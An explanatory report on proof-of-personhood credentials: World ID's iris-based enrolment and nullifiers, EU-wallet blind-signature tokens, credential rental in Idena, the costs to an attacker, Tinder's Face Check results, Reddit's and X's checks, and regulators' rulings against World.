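Without a trusted authority, the only direct way for two strangers to show that they are different people is to do something that one person couldn't do alone. For example, a site might give each account a puzzle to solve. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the least capable honest user, so someone with 50 times that user's resources can pass as 50 people. And unless all accounts have to solve their puzzles at the same time, one ordinary user can pass as any number of people by solving puzzles one after another.

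Letting members vouch for newcomers does not fix this. If three vouchers are enough, anyone who gets three fake accounts accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. Douceur also showed that an attacker doesn't need fake vouchers if members check newcomers at different times. On a site with 9,000 honest members, one person could get each group of three to vouch for a different name and end up with 3,000 accounts.

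The proof leaves a narrow exception when everyone is tested at once and participants have nearly equal resources. Computers differ enormously in power, but no person can be in two places at the same time. Pseudonym parties rely on this limit, and *Proof-of-Personhood*, by Borge, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, adapts them for cryptocurrencies. Everyone who wants a credential goes to a public place, the organisers close the entrances at a set time, and each person receives one credential. Holders can later prove that they belong to the group without revealing which member they are, as C4DT's *Proof-of-Personhood* describes. But someone has to make sure that the organisers don't keep extra credentials, and events in distant time zones have to happen simultaneously, at an awkward hour for some people, to stop a traveller from attending two.

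Idena, a blockchain launched in 2019, held its test online. Every one to three weeks, all participants had the same two minutes to solve six puzzles. In each, they had to recognise the order in which a set of pictures told a story. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) reports that bots did not manage to create fake accounts between August 2019 and May 2022. Anecdotally, some quick solvers could hold two accounts, or very rarely three. The puzzles would probably offer less protection today because AI models have improved so much since then.

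Other designs verify people through their relationships. *Personhood Credentials* (Ide and Sharma, 2025) compares several, including BrightID, which analyses who is connected to whom, and Proof of Humanity, where members vouch for one another. Their advantage is that no government or company has to certify anyone. Fake accounts can vouch for one another freely, but they need real people's cooperation to connect to the rest of the network. A tight cluster with few outside links is therefore suspicious, although a group of real friends who have just joined may look the same.

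In line with Douceur's conclusion, the remaining designs rely on an authority. World, a company that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded, built its own register of people by scanning their irises, whereas governments already have registers.

### What a personhood credential should do

Adler and colleagues don't favour any one of these methods. In their scheme, an issuer must limit each person to one credential and reduce the damage if the holder sells or loses it, for example by making it expire early. The credential's use must also be unlinkable, meaning the holder has a different pseudonym on each site and nobody can connect the pseudonyms, even if the issuer and the sites share all their records.

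A site could use proof-of-personhood credentials to enforce its rules against people it can't identify. If a dating app bans a spammer, the spammer can't return with the same credential, even though the app never learned their name. A site could also allow more than one account per credential. A forum could allow three, for example, so that someone could discuss an illness and their job under separate names.

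The scheme allows each person one credential from each issuer, rather than one in total, so that several issuers can exist. A single issuer would decide who can take part online and would hold everyone's enrolment data. But unlimited credentials would let one person pose as many, so Adler and colleagues argue for a small limit per person as a compromise.

### World ID, from iris to website

To get a World ID, a person looks into the Orb, a device that photographs their irises and checks that a living person is in front of the camera (a liveness check). The Orb turns the photographs into an iris code, a string of ones and zeros that describes the iris pattern. According to the project's white paper, written when it was called Worldcoin, the images themselves don't need to leave the Orb.

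The system then compares the new code with those of everyone already enrolled. Two photographs of the same eye never produce exactly the same code, so it looks for a close match. Every stored code is another chance for a false one. If two unrelated people match with probability *f* and *N* people have enrolled, the chance of wrongly turning a newcomer away is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

Porcelli cites World's own count of about 18 million verified people. At that size, *f* would have to be below about one in 1.8 billion for the system to wrongly reject fewer than 1% of newcomers. A stricter definition of a match lowers *f* but also lets more people enrol twice.

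A central database of iris codes would be dangerous because people can't change their irises the way they can change a stolen password. World splits each code into secret shares that different organisations hold. A simple version hides the digit 7 by picking two random digits, say 4 and 9, and then a third that makes the total end in 7 (here 4, because 4 + 9 + 4 = 17). Each organisation sees one random-looking digit, but together they can calculate with the hidden number.

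Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale MPC*, designed a more elaborate method that can search millions of split iris codes for a match. They also considered its use in Red Cross aid distribution, where people should not collect the same aid twice. Adopting split storage allowed World to delete its older iris codes, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Worldcoin Foundation Introduces SMPC System, Deletes Old Iris Codes*. A second version raised the number of organisations holding shares from two to three, according to Least Authority's security audit, *World* (2024). Biometric Update reported that in 2025 the organisations included the Korean university KAIST and a centre at UC Berkeley, and that neither of World's own two organisations held a share. The privacy of the codes depends on these organisations not pooling their shares.

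The one-per-person limit also depends on correct software. Least Authority's *MPC Circuit Security Audit Report* (2025) lists a missing check in World's code that "Allows Multiple Sign-Ups". A flaw like this could let someone sign up more than once without fooling the Orb or breaking the cryptography.

In the original design, the person's phone creates a secret key and publishes a commitment, a code calculated from the key that does not reveal it. The public list of commitments is the list of verified people. When the person logs in to a service, their phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Worldcoin's *Zero-knowledge proofs* gives the simpler example of a person proving they are over 18 without giving their age. Here the phone proves that it holds the key to one of the commitments on the list without revealing which one.

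That proof alone would let someone vote a thousand times, so the phone also sends a nullifier:

nullifier = hash(secret key, context)

A hash function turns its input into a code from which nobody can recover the input. The context names the site and the action, such as "vote in poll 12 on this forum". If the same person votes again, the phone produces the same nullifier and the forum rejects the vote. A different site gets an unrelated nullifier. The proof also shows that the phone calculated the nullifier correctly, so the person can't invent a new one.

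If everything is tied to one key, someone who loses their phone needs a new key, which would produce new nullifiers and allow a second vote. In April 2026, World ID 4.0 moved the credential from a single device to an account that works on several devices (Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*). Users can now replace and recover keys, and each nullifier can be used only once.

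World ID now generates nullifiers with the help of a group of computers, according to World ID's *Module nullifier*. In the Ethereum Foundation's general description of such schemes, the user's device disguises an input made from the credential and the context, the group processes it with a secret key without seeing the original input, and the device removes the disguise to get the nullifier. Someone who steals a credential's identifier can't calculate its nullifiers without the group, which makes it harder to trace the holder's past activity. But an attack that overloads the group could stop people from proving anything.

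### Tokens from an EU identity wallet

European Union law requires every member state to offer residents a free digital identity wallet by December 2026. The wallet holds a signed identity record that is unique to each person within that country. A site that read this record directly would learn too much, because the record is recognisable wherever it appears. The site would also have to register with the authorities before asking for it.

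Porcelli therefore puts one registered issuer between the wallet and the sites. Once per validity period, the user's browser requests tokens from the issuer. The issuer requests proof that the wallet holds a valid identity record, but no name or other detail. The wallet also supplies a pseudonym, which the issuer uses to count the tokens the person has received. The issuer then uses a blind signature to sign *k* tokens without seeing them.

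In a small example of how that is possible, the issuer publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. The browser chooses 9 as its token and the random number 2 to disguise it. Every result below is the remainder after division by 33.

1. The browser calculates 9 × 2³ = 72, which leaves 6, and sends the 6.
2. The issuer signs by calculating 6⁷, which leaves 30, and returns the 30.
3. The browser divides by its disguise, 2, and gets the signature 15.
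4. A site later checks that 15³ = 3,375 leaves 9, the token.

The issuer has seen only 6 and 30, and the site sees only 9 and 15. A different token with a different disguise could also have produced 6, so the issuer and the site can't match their records. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, because anyone could work out the secret 7 from numbers this small.

When a user visits a site, the site asks the browser for a token signed by an issuer it trusts. The browser sends one, and the site checks the signature without contacting the issuer. If the signature is valid and the token hasn't been used there before, the site opens a session. Unused tokens expire when the issuer changes its key.

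People who publish a site can have the issuer blind-sign the site's address in the same way. This would show readers or a search engine that a person vouches for the site, but not that the person wrote its pages.

Porcelli's limit on how many visitors one person can appear as on one site in a validity period is

visitors ≤ *k*₁ + *k*₂ + …

with one *k* for each issuer that the site accepts. This limit does not hold with today's wallets. They must let users create several pseudonyms for the same issuer and delete old ones, and every new pseudonym can collect another *k* tokens. Porcelli acknowledges this and is waiting for wallets that allow only one pseudonym per person.

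Even then, *k* would have to be large, because the same tokens cover all of a person's browsing. Someone who receives 300 tokens a month could spend them all on one forum and appear there as 300 visitors. That limit might be enough to slow a crawler, but it is useless for counting votes. Porcelli's long-term version sets *k* at 1 by having the wallet prove possession of the identity record in zero knowledge and create a separate pseudonym for each site. It would suit votes and comments, but no wallet supports it yet.

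### What each party learns

Suppose Alice uses a forum, a dating app and a news site. The table shows what her proofs reveal, assuming her phone and browser work as designed.

| Party | World ID | Porcelli's tokens, as deployable now |
|---|---|---|
| The issuer | Someone with her iris code enrolled, but not where she uses the credential | The holder of her identity record collected tokens, and when, but not where she spends them |
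| The forum | A nullifier that exposes a second vote | A valid token that says nothing about her other visits |
| All three sites together | Three unrelated nullifiers | Three unrelated tokens |
| The issuer and the sites together | No match between her enrolment and a nullifier | No match between her and a token, though the times of a refill and a visit could give her away |

The sites can still recognise Alice in other ways. She gives the dating app her photographs, and all three sites can see her IP address. Adler and colleagues note that a credential doesn't stop sites from tracking people through their browsers.

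The government learns more if it runs the token issuer, because it can then see which citizens collect tokens and how often. It can also stop someone from getting new tokens by cancelling their identity record, although the tokens they already hold stay valid until the period ends. Each token identifies its issuer, so a token from a national issuer reveals the holder's country.

### Rented people in Idena

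All of these protocols can show that a person took part, but none can show that the same person controls the account afterwards. Idena discouraged account sales by locking up 20% of an account's earnings. A seller could withdraw that money after the sale, which closed the account and left the buyer with nothing. But operators found that they could keep the account's secret key themselves and pay someone to take each test.

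Ohlhaver and colleagues first noticed groups of accounts that sent their earnings to the same address at the same time. Someone had also altered Idena's software to hide the keys from the people taking the tests. In 2020 a Russian operator admitted to paying more than 500 participants. An Indonesian operator, who had requested improvements to the mobile app as if they were an ordinary user, turned out to have more than 1,400 paid accounts.

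By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of Idena's accounts and almost half of its rewards. Three of them had 19% of the accounts. Requiring everyone to retake the test every few weeks did not prevent this, because the operators could pay the same people to come back.

The 40% figure is inferred from transactions. All 31 of the largest groups showed signs that someone other than the participant held the keys, but people who willingly hired a manager for their accounts would leave the same traces. Ohlhaver and colleagues argue that most were "puppets", partly because there were few of the complaints or advertisements that a genuine service would attract, but that absence is weak evidence of exploitation. For a site that counts votes, the distinction hardly matters, because one operator controls the accounts either way. Nikulin is also a founder of Idena, so he had little reason to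 exaggerate its failure.

Idena paid people for holding accounts. A forum or dating app normally doesn't, but a spammer could pay them instead. Scam compounds might not need to pay anyone. The division that Gressel and colleagues described had about 300 staff, and its managers could force trafficked workers to verify accounts with their own irises or identity documents. Personhood checks would approve these workers because they are real people. The checks would help after a site banned an account, because the compound would need a new person to open another one there.

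Repeated biometric checks would make credentials harder to rent out than repeated puzzles do, because the original holder has to be present for each check. Participants in Ide and Sharma's 23 interviews suggested such checks, along with credentials that expire, but the interviews can't show how many users would put up with them. Porcelli mentions two cryptographic deterrents that aren't part of any existing standard: one reveals a token's owner after too many uses, and the other lets a buyer steal the seller's secret.

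### What 10,000 accounts would cost

*The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* suggests judging a system by what an attacker pays for each account after the first. In the paper's ideal system, the first account is free and the second is infinitely expensive. There is no well-documented price for renting a credential to use on social media, but several related prices give a rough range.

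| Basis for the price | Per account | 10,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Paid CAPTCHA solving, for comparison | $0.0001–$0.005 | $1–$50 |
| 15 minutes at the median wage in Indonesia or Russia | $0.18–$0.55 | $1,800–$5,450 |
| Median reward for one Idena test | $14 | $140,000 |
| Median bounty on a marketplace where AI agents hire people | $25 | $250,000 |

The wage figures come from Ohlhaver and colleagues, who assumed that operators paid local wages but did not have observations of the payments. The reward is what an account earned, so a participant who understood the system might have demanded about that much. Porcelli cites the $25 bounty from a study of a marketplace whose tasks include credential fraud and getting around login checks, but the bounty is not specifically a rental price.

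Whether the cost would deter abuse depends on which estimate is right. A few thousand dollars would not deter a well-funded political campaign, but $250,000 would ruin most spam businesses. Even the lowest estimate is 36 times the cost of solving CAPTCHAs.

These figures could change with the details of a scheme. An operator who rents 10,000 people can use them on every site that accepts the credential, so the cost per account falls as more sites join. With Porcelli's tokens and *k* at 100, the operator would need 100 people to appear as 10,000 visitors on one site, which would cost $2,500 at the highest price in the table. A monthly in-person check would raise the cost. If each check cost another $25 per person, 10,000 accounts would cost $3 million a year.

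Recruiting people may be harder than paying them. Idena's three largest operators had about 2,900 accounts between them, so a network of 10,000 would need more than three times as many people, any of whom could reveal the scheme. The operator of a large rented network also loses more if the site finds it, because a person whose account is banned can't verify another one.

Personhood checks would therefore do most to stop spam that needs many accounts and earns little from each, such as fake votes and mass posting, and much less to stop romance scams. Scam workers in the interviews already used identities that cost $70 to $100 each, and the average reported loss to romance fraud in one quarter of 2025 was about $35,500, so another $25 would not matter. Adler and colleagues describe a dating user who gets one verified account and hands it to an AI to deceive matches. They expect that person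 to do less damage with one profile than with many. That is probably true overall, but the user could still deceive matches with one profile.

### The issuer's power

Accepting several issuers lets in more honest people, but it also raises the number of accounts each person can have. If a forum accepts five issuers and each gives one credential per person, someone who qualifies for all five can open five accounts. Five votes from one person may be tolerable in a poll with 20,000 voters but could decide a poll with 20. A site could lower the number by accepting fewer issuers, but that would exclude people who can't or won't use the remaining ones.

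A dishonest issuer is more dangerous than a dishonest user. It could sign tokens for software, or sign far more than *k* per person, and every site that trusts it would accept them. Because the signatures are blind, nobody could tell the fake tokens from the real ones. The only remedy in Porcelli's design is to stop accepting that issuer's key, which also invalidates the tokens of its honest users. Who would make that decision, and how quickly, is still open.

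Issuers can also refuse people. The European scheme leaves out anyone without an EU identity record or a suitable phone. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) objects to relying on identity documents at all, because the holders are "vulnerable to exclusion, identity loss or theft, and coercion". It argues for a right to take part online that doesn't depend on documents, and explores pseudonym parties as one way to provide it. These events would make exclusion by a government less likely, but could exclude people who can't travel to them.

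### AI agents and signed requests

Alice may want an AI agent to read news sites for her. Under Porcelli's design, the agent uses her tokens and sites can't tell it from her, but the number of tokens limits how much it can do. If she gets 10 tokens a month for a site, and each opens a one-hour session limited to 100 pages, her agent can fetch at most 1,000 pages a month from that site. If the agent uses all the tokens, she has none left for herself.

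This works for reading, but a shop or bank needs to know whose agent it is dealing with and what the agent may do. Other proposals extend the standards behind "log in with" buttons so that a person can give an agent limited permissions under their own name. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that companies are looking for ways to verify agents as these become more common. World's April 2026 upgrade includes tools that connect an agent to a verified person, which gives the site someone to hold responsible but doesn't show that the agent is following that person's instructions.

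Some software, such as a search engine's crawler, has no individual user behind it. With Web Bot Auth, a standard under development, the crawler signs each request and its operator publishes the key sites use to check the signature. Sites can then admit the crawlers they want, and a spammer can't get in just by claiming to be Google. A signature identifies the operator but does not show that the operator behaves well. A spam bot can also leave its requests unsigned and pose as a person, so signatures help most on sites that ask unsigned visitors for some other proof.

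### Why a passkey or device token shows less

A passkey is a login key that a phone or computer stores in place of a password, and the owner usually unlocks it with a fingerprint or their face. The site receives only a signature made with the key, which shows that the visitor holds the same key as last time. This doesn't prove that a different person is behind each account, because one person can create any number of passkeys for different accounts, and software can create and use them too.

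Device tokens show that a request comes from a genuine device. Apple already vouches for its devices this way so that users can skip some CAPTCHAs. Like Porcelli's tokens, these use blind signatures. But one person can own several devices, and a spammer can run a roomful of phones. Adler and colleagues make the same objection to phone numbers, email addresses and hardware security keys, which aren't scarce enough to show that two accounts have different owners.

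PACT, which Mozilla announced in June 2026, would let browsers prove that a user has something harder to obtain in bulk, such as a long-standing account, a subscription or a phone number. Porcelli objects that these cost an attacker no more than they cost an honest user. He also points out that PACT's current draft gives each credential only one nullifier per period, shared by all sites. Sites could therefore either recognise a visitor across sites or limit the visitor to one site per period.

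The objection about cost also applies to personhood credentials once people rent them out. A phone may well cost a spammer more than $25, but the spammer can keep using it for new accounts unless the issuer or the site tracks it. If a site bans a personhood credential, however, it excludes the person who holds it, and the spammer has to find someone else.

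## Human checks in use: results from Tinder, Reddit and X, and rulings on World

Large platforms have mostly started with simpler checks than the personhood credentials that cryptographers propose. Tinder, Reddit and X each ask some users to show that a person is present, but they differ in which users they check and what passing the check shows.

| Check | Who takes it | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
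|---|---|---|---|
| Tinder's Face Check | All new users | A living person whose face matches the profile photos | Whether that person is honest |
| World ID badge on Tinder | Users who want the badge | A person whose irises World has enrolled only once | Whether the photos show that person |
| Reddit's check | Accounts that look suspicious | A person was available to take the check | Who runs the account afterwards |
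| X's liveness check | Accounts that X asks to take it | A living face, or a face or finger that unlocks the phone | How many other accounts that person has |

### How Face Check works

Tinder comes closest to admitting only verified people. According to Match Group's *First-of-Its-Kind Face Check Technology Helps Confirm Users Are Real* (2025), a new member records a short video selfie in the app. Software checks that a living person is in front of the camera and that the face matches the profile photos, and looks for the same face on other accounts. By October 2025 the check was compulsory for new users in seven countries and California. Match Group has since required it for all new users of Tinder and Hinge, another of its dating apps.

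Someone who copies a stranger's photographs should fail the selfie check, because their live face won't match the photographs. That removes the kind of fake profile that is easiest to make. The check does much less against scammers who use their own faces, or against a scam compound that makes a worker sit for the selfie and then gives the account to someone else.

Searching for duplicates is harder than matching one face to a few photos. Tinder has about 50 million users a month. If it held a face record for each of them, then to wrongly flag fewer than 1% of newcomers, the search would have to match unrelated faces less than once in 5 billion comparisons. Identical twins could still be flagged as duplicates. It therefore seems safer to investigate a duplicate match than to refuse the person outright.

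Checking people as they join makes a much larger share of refusals correct, because bad accounts are far more common among sign-ups than among established users. The FTC alleged in 2019 that scammers made up as many as 25% to 30% of Match.com's new members each day. Suppose a check stops 60% of bad accounts and wrongly refuses 2% of honest people. Among 1,000 newcomers, 250 of them bad, it would stop 150 bad accounts and refuse 15 honest people, so 91% of refusals would be correct. Among a million existing users, 0.5% of them bad, it would stop 3,000 bad accounts and refuse 19,900 honest people, so only 13% of refusals would be correct.

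### What the 60% figure measures

Match Group has published several results for Face Check, and they are not all for the same thing.

| Reported | App and place | What fell | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Tinder, early markets | Exposure to potential bad actors | Over 60% |
| October 2025 | Tinder, early markets | Reports of bad actors | Over 40% |
| February 2026 | Tinder, markets with Face Check | Interactions with bad actors | More than 50% |
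| May 2026 | Hinge, key markets | Interactions with bad actors | 20–30% |
| October 2026 | Tinder, US pilots | Interactions with scam accounts | 70% |
| October 2026 | Every market with Face Check | Exposure to bad actors | Roughly 60% |

The February figure comes from Match Group's *Tinder Sparks Coverage, a Core Engagement Metric for Conversations, Increased 4% Y/Y* (2026) and the Hinge figure from its *Tinder Registrations Returned to Y/Y Growth in March* (2026). "Exposure" and "interactions" may be the same measure, since the company attaches the same footnote to both. Match Group takes a random weighted sample of profile views and calculates how many were of bad actors, who include spammers, scammers and bots.

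This is a better measure than a count of removed accounts because it weights each fake profile by how many people see it. But Match Group does not explain how it decides which of the sampled profiles are bad. If its reviewers recognise only clumsy fakes, a check that keeps those out will seem to solve most of the problem.

The two Tinder figures from October 2025 show exposure falling by more than reports did, possibly because people report some real users too. If about a third of the reports concerned people whom Face Check doesn't affect, such as rude but genuine daters, a 60% fall in the rest would lower total reports by 40%.

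A larger problem is that Face Check wasn't the only change. The company attributed the October 2025 results to Face Check "coupled with other recent safety initiatives". Congress's Joint Economic Committee spent about a year investigating scams on the company's apps, and Inland News Today carried an NBC News report on the findings, *Romance scammers are getting harder to catch. The consequences are costly* (2026). It lists new detection models from mid-2025 to mid-2026, and 169 new automated rules and 108 revised ones in 2026 alone. The later figures are for markets where Face Check was in use, but these other changes overlapped with it.

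A change in Tinder's recommendations could also have moved the figure. *Congressional probe faults Match Group* (Greig, 2026) reports the committee's finding that Match Group knew Tinder was more likely to show a profile if it belonged to a bad actor. If Tinder corrected that, exposure to bad actors would fall even if no scammers left.

The committee also found that views of the median scammer's profile rose by more than 700% between May 2024 and December 2025. Total exposure could still have fallen by 60%, because it depends on both the number of bad profiles and how often people see each one. If the average number of views per profile also rose eightfold, a 95% drop in the number of bad profiles would produce that fall. The average may also have risen much less than the median, if a few profiles had always attracted most of the views. Either way, the scammers still on Tinder at the end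 of 2025 seem to have been reaching more people each.

Investigators also objected to Match Group counting scammers and spammers together, which could hide a failure to remove scammers. For example, if nine in ten views of bad actors are of spam bots and the tenth is of a romance scammer, a check that removed two-thirds of the spam and no scammers would still reduce exposure by 60%. The 70% fall that Match Group reported to the committee was for scam accounts, which counts against this worry if the company sorted the accounts correctly.

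Hinge, which has the same owner as Tinder, introduced the same kind of check and saw a fall of 20% to 30%, less than half of what the company reports for most of Tinder. Hinge may have had fewer of the easily made fakes that a selfie stops, or Tinder's other changes may account for much of its improvement. Either way, a dating service that copied Face Check could not count on a 60% fall.

Nearly 1.5 million bad actors matched with someone on Tinder or Hinge in the first nine months of 2025, and nearly 500,000 of them exchanged contact details with a match. If 60% fewer had matched with someone, about 600,000 still would have. Senator Maggie Hassan, who launched the investigation with Senator Marsha Blackburn, said the new measures had dramatically reduced matches with scammers but that gaps remained. Match Group's head of trust and safety, Yoel Roth, replied that the report "mischaracterizes"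 the company's work, much of which was under way before the committee began.

Dating services can also limit some harm after a match. In September 2026 Congress passed a bill that would make them notify anyone who had been in contact with a suspected scammer, even if the account was already gone. The bill was awaiting the president's signature in mid-October. An emailed warning could reach people whom a scammer had persuaded to delete the app.

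### What an independent test would need

Match Group introduced Face Check market by market, so it could quite easily have run a fair test. It could have chosen at random which markets got the check first, kept its other detection rules the same everywhere for a few months, and compared markets with and without the check. Outside reviewers would then have judged a random sample of profile views without knowing which market or month each came from.

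A sample of 10,000 views could be enough. If 2% of views were of bad actors, the sample would include about 200 such views. After a 60% fall, another 10,000 would include about 80, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

The comparison would need to account for scammers who move from markets with Face Check to markets without it. Such moves would make the gap between the two exaggerate the benefit, some of which would vanish once every market had the check. Researchers could watch for this by tracking whether exposure to scammers rose in the markets without Face Check. They should also check whether scammers moved to other apps, as far as other companies allow it.

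How often honest users fail matters just as much in such a test. Match Group says the effect on revenue was minimal, but revenue barely reflects the loss of people who fail a check while signing up, because they were never paying customers. Researchers could recruit people of different ages and skin tones, people with facial differences and people with old phones, and count how many passed. If all of 1,500 volunteers passed, the failure rate for people like them would probably be below 0.2%.

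The same test could measure how often deepfakes pass the check, if testers tried to enrol several hundred synthetic faces with the company's permission. An attacker can show the camera a fake face or try to replace the camera's video with a synthetic one before the app receives it. The 40% of exposure that remains on Tinder could come from such attacks, from profiles older than the check, or from people who used their own faces. Match Group's figures don't separate these sources, and each would need a different response.

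### An optional badge on the same app

Tinder also lets users link a World ID, the credential that World issues after an iris scan. The scan is optional, and users without one only lack a badge, although some news outlets reported that Tinder was making it compulsory. Axios described the April 2026 launch as an expansion from Japan to the United States, while Mobile ID World's *World ID Verified-Human Badge Goes Global on Tinder* (2026) described it as worldwide.

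Tinder receives proof that the account belongs to a unique person, but not the person's name or iris data. The badge and Face Check each partly make up for the other's weaknesses. A World ID holder could put someone else's photographs on a profile, but Face Check should catch this. A person who got past Face Check's duplicate search could open several accounts but, if World's enrolment works, could verify only one of them with a World ID.

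For now the badge can't protect many people, because few have it. Suppose 4% of 100,000 profiles are fake, and that 2% of honest users and 0.1% of scammers have the badge. Of the 1,924 profiles with a badge, 99.8% would be honest. The fake share among the rest would rise from 4% to about 4.1%. Dating only badge holders would be much safer, but it would rule out 98% of the honest people on the app. The badge would barely help users who date everyone, because so many honest people lack it that its absence is no reason for suspicion.

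Tinder encourages people to verify by giving them five free Boosts, which it normally sells. Each makes a profile up to ten times as visible for half an hour, so five can bring up to 25 hours' worth of ordinary views in two and a half hours. This is a sensible reward for genuine users, but a scammer who rents a World ID gets the same extra views, plus a badge that makes people less wary. Tinder could limit this by spreading the Boosts over several months, so that accounts removed early would miss the later ones.

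### Reddit asks the suspects, X accepts a fingerprint

In March 2026, Reddit announced a narrower policy, along with labels for permitted bots. Reddit asks for proof that a human is behind an account only when the account looks suspicious, so most users never see the check.

Asking flagged accounts for proof that they are human is a much better use of an unreliable detector than banning them all. In the earlier example of a site with a million accounts, 0.5% of them bots, the detector flagged 4,750 bots and 19,900 people, so only 19% of removals would be correct if the site banned every flagged account. If the site asks for proof instead, and 95% of the flagged people and 10% of the flagged bots pass, it removes 4,275 bots and 995 people, and 81% of removals are correct.

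Testing every account would be far worse for honest users, because 49,750 people would fail at the same pass rates. But under Reddit's approach, the 250 bots the detector missed are never checked, and an operator who learns what triggers the check can try to avoid it. The owner of a suspicious account could also keep a person on hand to pass the check, then go back to running the account with software.

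X added liveness checks in October 2026. A user can record a selfie video, which sends an image of their face away for examination, or use Face ID or Touch ID, which unlock an Apple device with a face or a fingerprint. Face ID and Touch ID make the comparison on the device, and the app receives only a pass or fail result.

Checking on the device protects privacy well but, as with a passkey, X can't use it to confirm that two accounts belong to different people. Attackers can also choose the option that is easiest to pass, so the check is only as strong as that option.

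If one worker needed ten seconds per account and X set no limit on the number of accounts per phone, confirming 10,000 accounts would take roughly 28 hours. At the lowest wage used earlier to price rented credentials, that labor would cost about $20, compared with $1,800 for renting credentials from 10,000 different people. X could raise that cost a lot by limiting how many accounts one phone can confirm. Even without a limit, the check stops operators who run everything on servers and have no phones.

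Neither Reddit nor X appears to have published results comparable to Match Group's. The most useful figure would be the share of challenged accounts that pass, split by whether later evidence showed them to be bots. A high failure rate alone could mean that the check catches many bots or that many people find it too much trouble.

### How many people World has verified

World had verified about 17.9 million people by mid-April 2026, according to Axios. That is roughly one person in 450 worldwide. Global Dating Insights' *Tinder and Zoom to integrate World ID eye scanning* (2026) adds that people had used the ID 450 million times, or 25 times per verified person on average. A small group of frequent users could account for most of that use, while many others never used the ID again after signing up.

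Some of World's newer partners give people a practical reason to have a World ID. Zoom plans to use it against deepfake impostors on video calls, DocuSign is testing it for electronic signatures, and World offers musicians a way to reserve tickets for verified humans. Each company chooses the level of verification it requires, so "verified with World ID" can mean different things on different services.

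To enrol, a person has to find an Orb and be scanned in person. Mobile ID World reports that a partner company is putting scanners in 3,000 shops in Japan, where many of the people in Tinder's pilot enrolled. Few countries have scanners at close to that density, and authorities in several countries have made World stop.

### Why regulators ordered World to stop

World, called Worldcoin until October 2024, gave most people who enrolled some of its own cryptocurrency. Courts and data protection authorities have objected to the payment, the amount of data it collected, or both.

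| Where | When | Main objections | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | March 2024 | Too little information, enrolment of minors, no way to withdraw consent | Stop for up to three months |
| Hong Kong | May 2024 | Excessive collection, storage for up to ten years | Stop scanning irises and faces |
| Bavaria | December 2024 | No adequate way to delete data, missing consent for some steps | Set up proper deletion, erase some older records |
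| Kenya | May 2025 | Consent induced with cryptocurrency, no adequate impact assessment | Delete the data within seven days |
| Philippines | October 2025 | Consent induced with money, excessive collection | Stop processing |
| Thailand | November 2025 | Consent exchanged for tokens | Stop, and delete about 1.2 million people's data |

European data protection law, which many other countries have followed, treats biometric data as especially sensitive. Companies usually need explicit consent to use it, and people must give that consent freely and know what they are agreeing to. Kenya's High Court and the Philippine privacy commission concluded that an offer of money had undermined people's freedom to consent.

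Payment doesn't make every agreement invalid, since people often accept money for unpleasant or risky things, including medical trials. The objection is stronger for iris scans because the people most likely to accept were those who most needed the money. They also couldn't undo the decision the way they could leave a job or a trial, because their irises stay the same for life. Many had little idea what the scan was for, which would have been a problem even without the tokens.

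Payment also makes the credential less reliable. Someone who enrols for the tokens and has no use for the ID loses nothing by giving it away. Thai authorities reported that recruiters had hired people to have their irises scanned on behalf of others. If the recruiter supplies the phone, the recruiter gets the secret key, while World's records still show a real and unique human. Idena's operators had done much the same with paid test-takers.

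Hong Kong's privacy commissioner made the most detailed argument that World collected too much data. The commissioner said World did not need face photographs to confirm that visitors were living humans, because staff at the scanning sites could see that they were. The commissioner also objected that World could keep images for up to ten years to train its AI. These objections are persuasive for the face photographs but weaker for the iris scans, because staff can't tell by looking at a visitor whether that person has already enrolled elsewhere.

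### Whether a new design answers the objections

World now splits each iris code among several organisations and has deleted its older collection of codes. It appealed against the Bavarian order, arguing that the split codes are anonymous and that the regulator was largely examining practices World had already replaced.

Splitting the codes addresses part of the case against World, because stolen codes are much less dangerous when they are split. But it doesn't change how World obtained people's consent, and the Philippine and Thai regulators, who objected to payment, issued their orders more than a year after World introduced split storage. Kenya's ruling, by contrast, covered scans from before the government suspended the project in August 2023, so it has little bearing on the current system.

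Bavaria's order raises a harder problem for any one-per-person scheme. European law gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances, but World has to keep something derived from each iris to recognise a person who tries to enrol twice. If it erases that record, the person can enrol again as a new user.

This would be harmless if World cancelled the old credential at the same moment and the person had always behaved well. But if a dating app has banned a scammer's World ID, the scammer could ask World to erase everything, enrol again, and return with a credential that is new to the app. Keeping the record would make the ban last but limit the right to erasure. A waiting period between erasure and a new enrolment might be a workable compromise because it would slow repeat offenders, but World would need to keep a record of the person for that period.

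The Thai order could similarly allow people to get a second ID elsewhere if World deletes their codes without cancelling their existing IDs. The order covers about 1.2 million people, equal to almost 7% of the total World reported the following April.

### Who cannot or will not verify

Researchers know much less about the people these checks shut out than about the checks themselves. In the main study of how people see personhood credentials, Ide and Sharma interviewed 23 adults in the US, the EU and the UK in October 2024. They recruited participants through social media and two websites for paid research participants, and each interview took an hour and a half.

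The participants differed greatly from the people who use dating apps or forums. 87% had a bachelor's degree, 65% had a background in technology and 83% were between 25 and 44 years old. All already used services that had required them to verify their personhood. The study can therefore help designers learn what confuses or worries capable users, but it almost certainly missed people who have no documents or who give up when a site asks for them.

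Even a random sample of 23 people would be too small, because nearly a third of such samples would include no one with a difficulty that affects one person in 20.

The obstacles differ between checks. A scheme that relies on identity documents excludes the hundreds of millions of people who have none. A selfie check needs no documents, but it requires a decent camera and a face that the software handles well. It may cause trouble for people who cover their faces for religious reasons, or whose appearance has changed since their photos. To be scanned by an Orb, people have to travel to one. Some people could pass a check but refuse to take it, for example because they are hiding from a violent former partner or fear their government.

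Sites can help by offering several ways to pass a human check, but attackers can use each one too, as X's options show. A forum could therefore limit what people who take an easier route can do at first, for example by letting them post but not vote. This would harm honest newcomers much less than refusing them, and the accounts would be of little use to an attacker who wants 10,000 votes.

### What age checks have already shown

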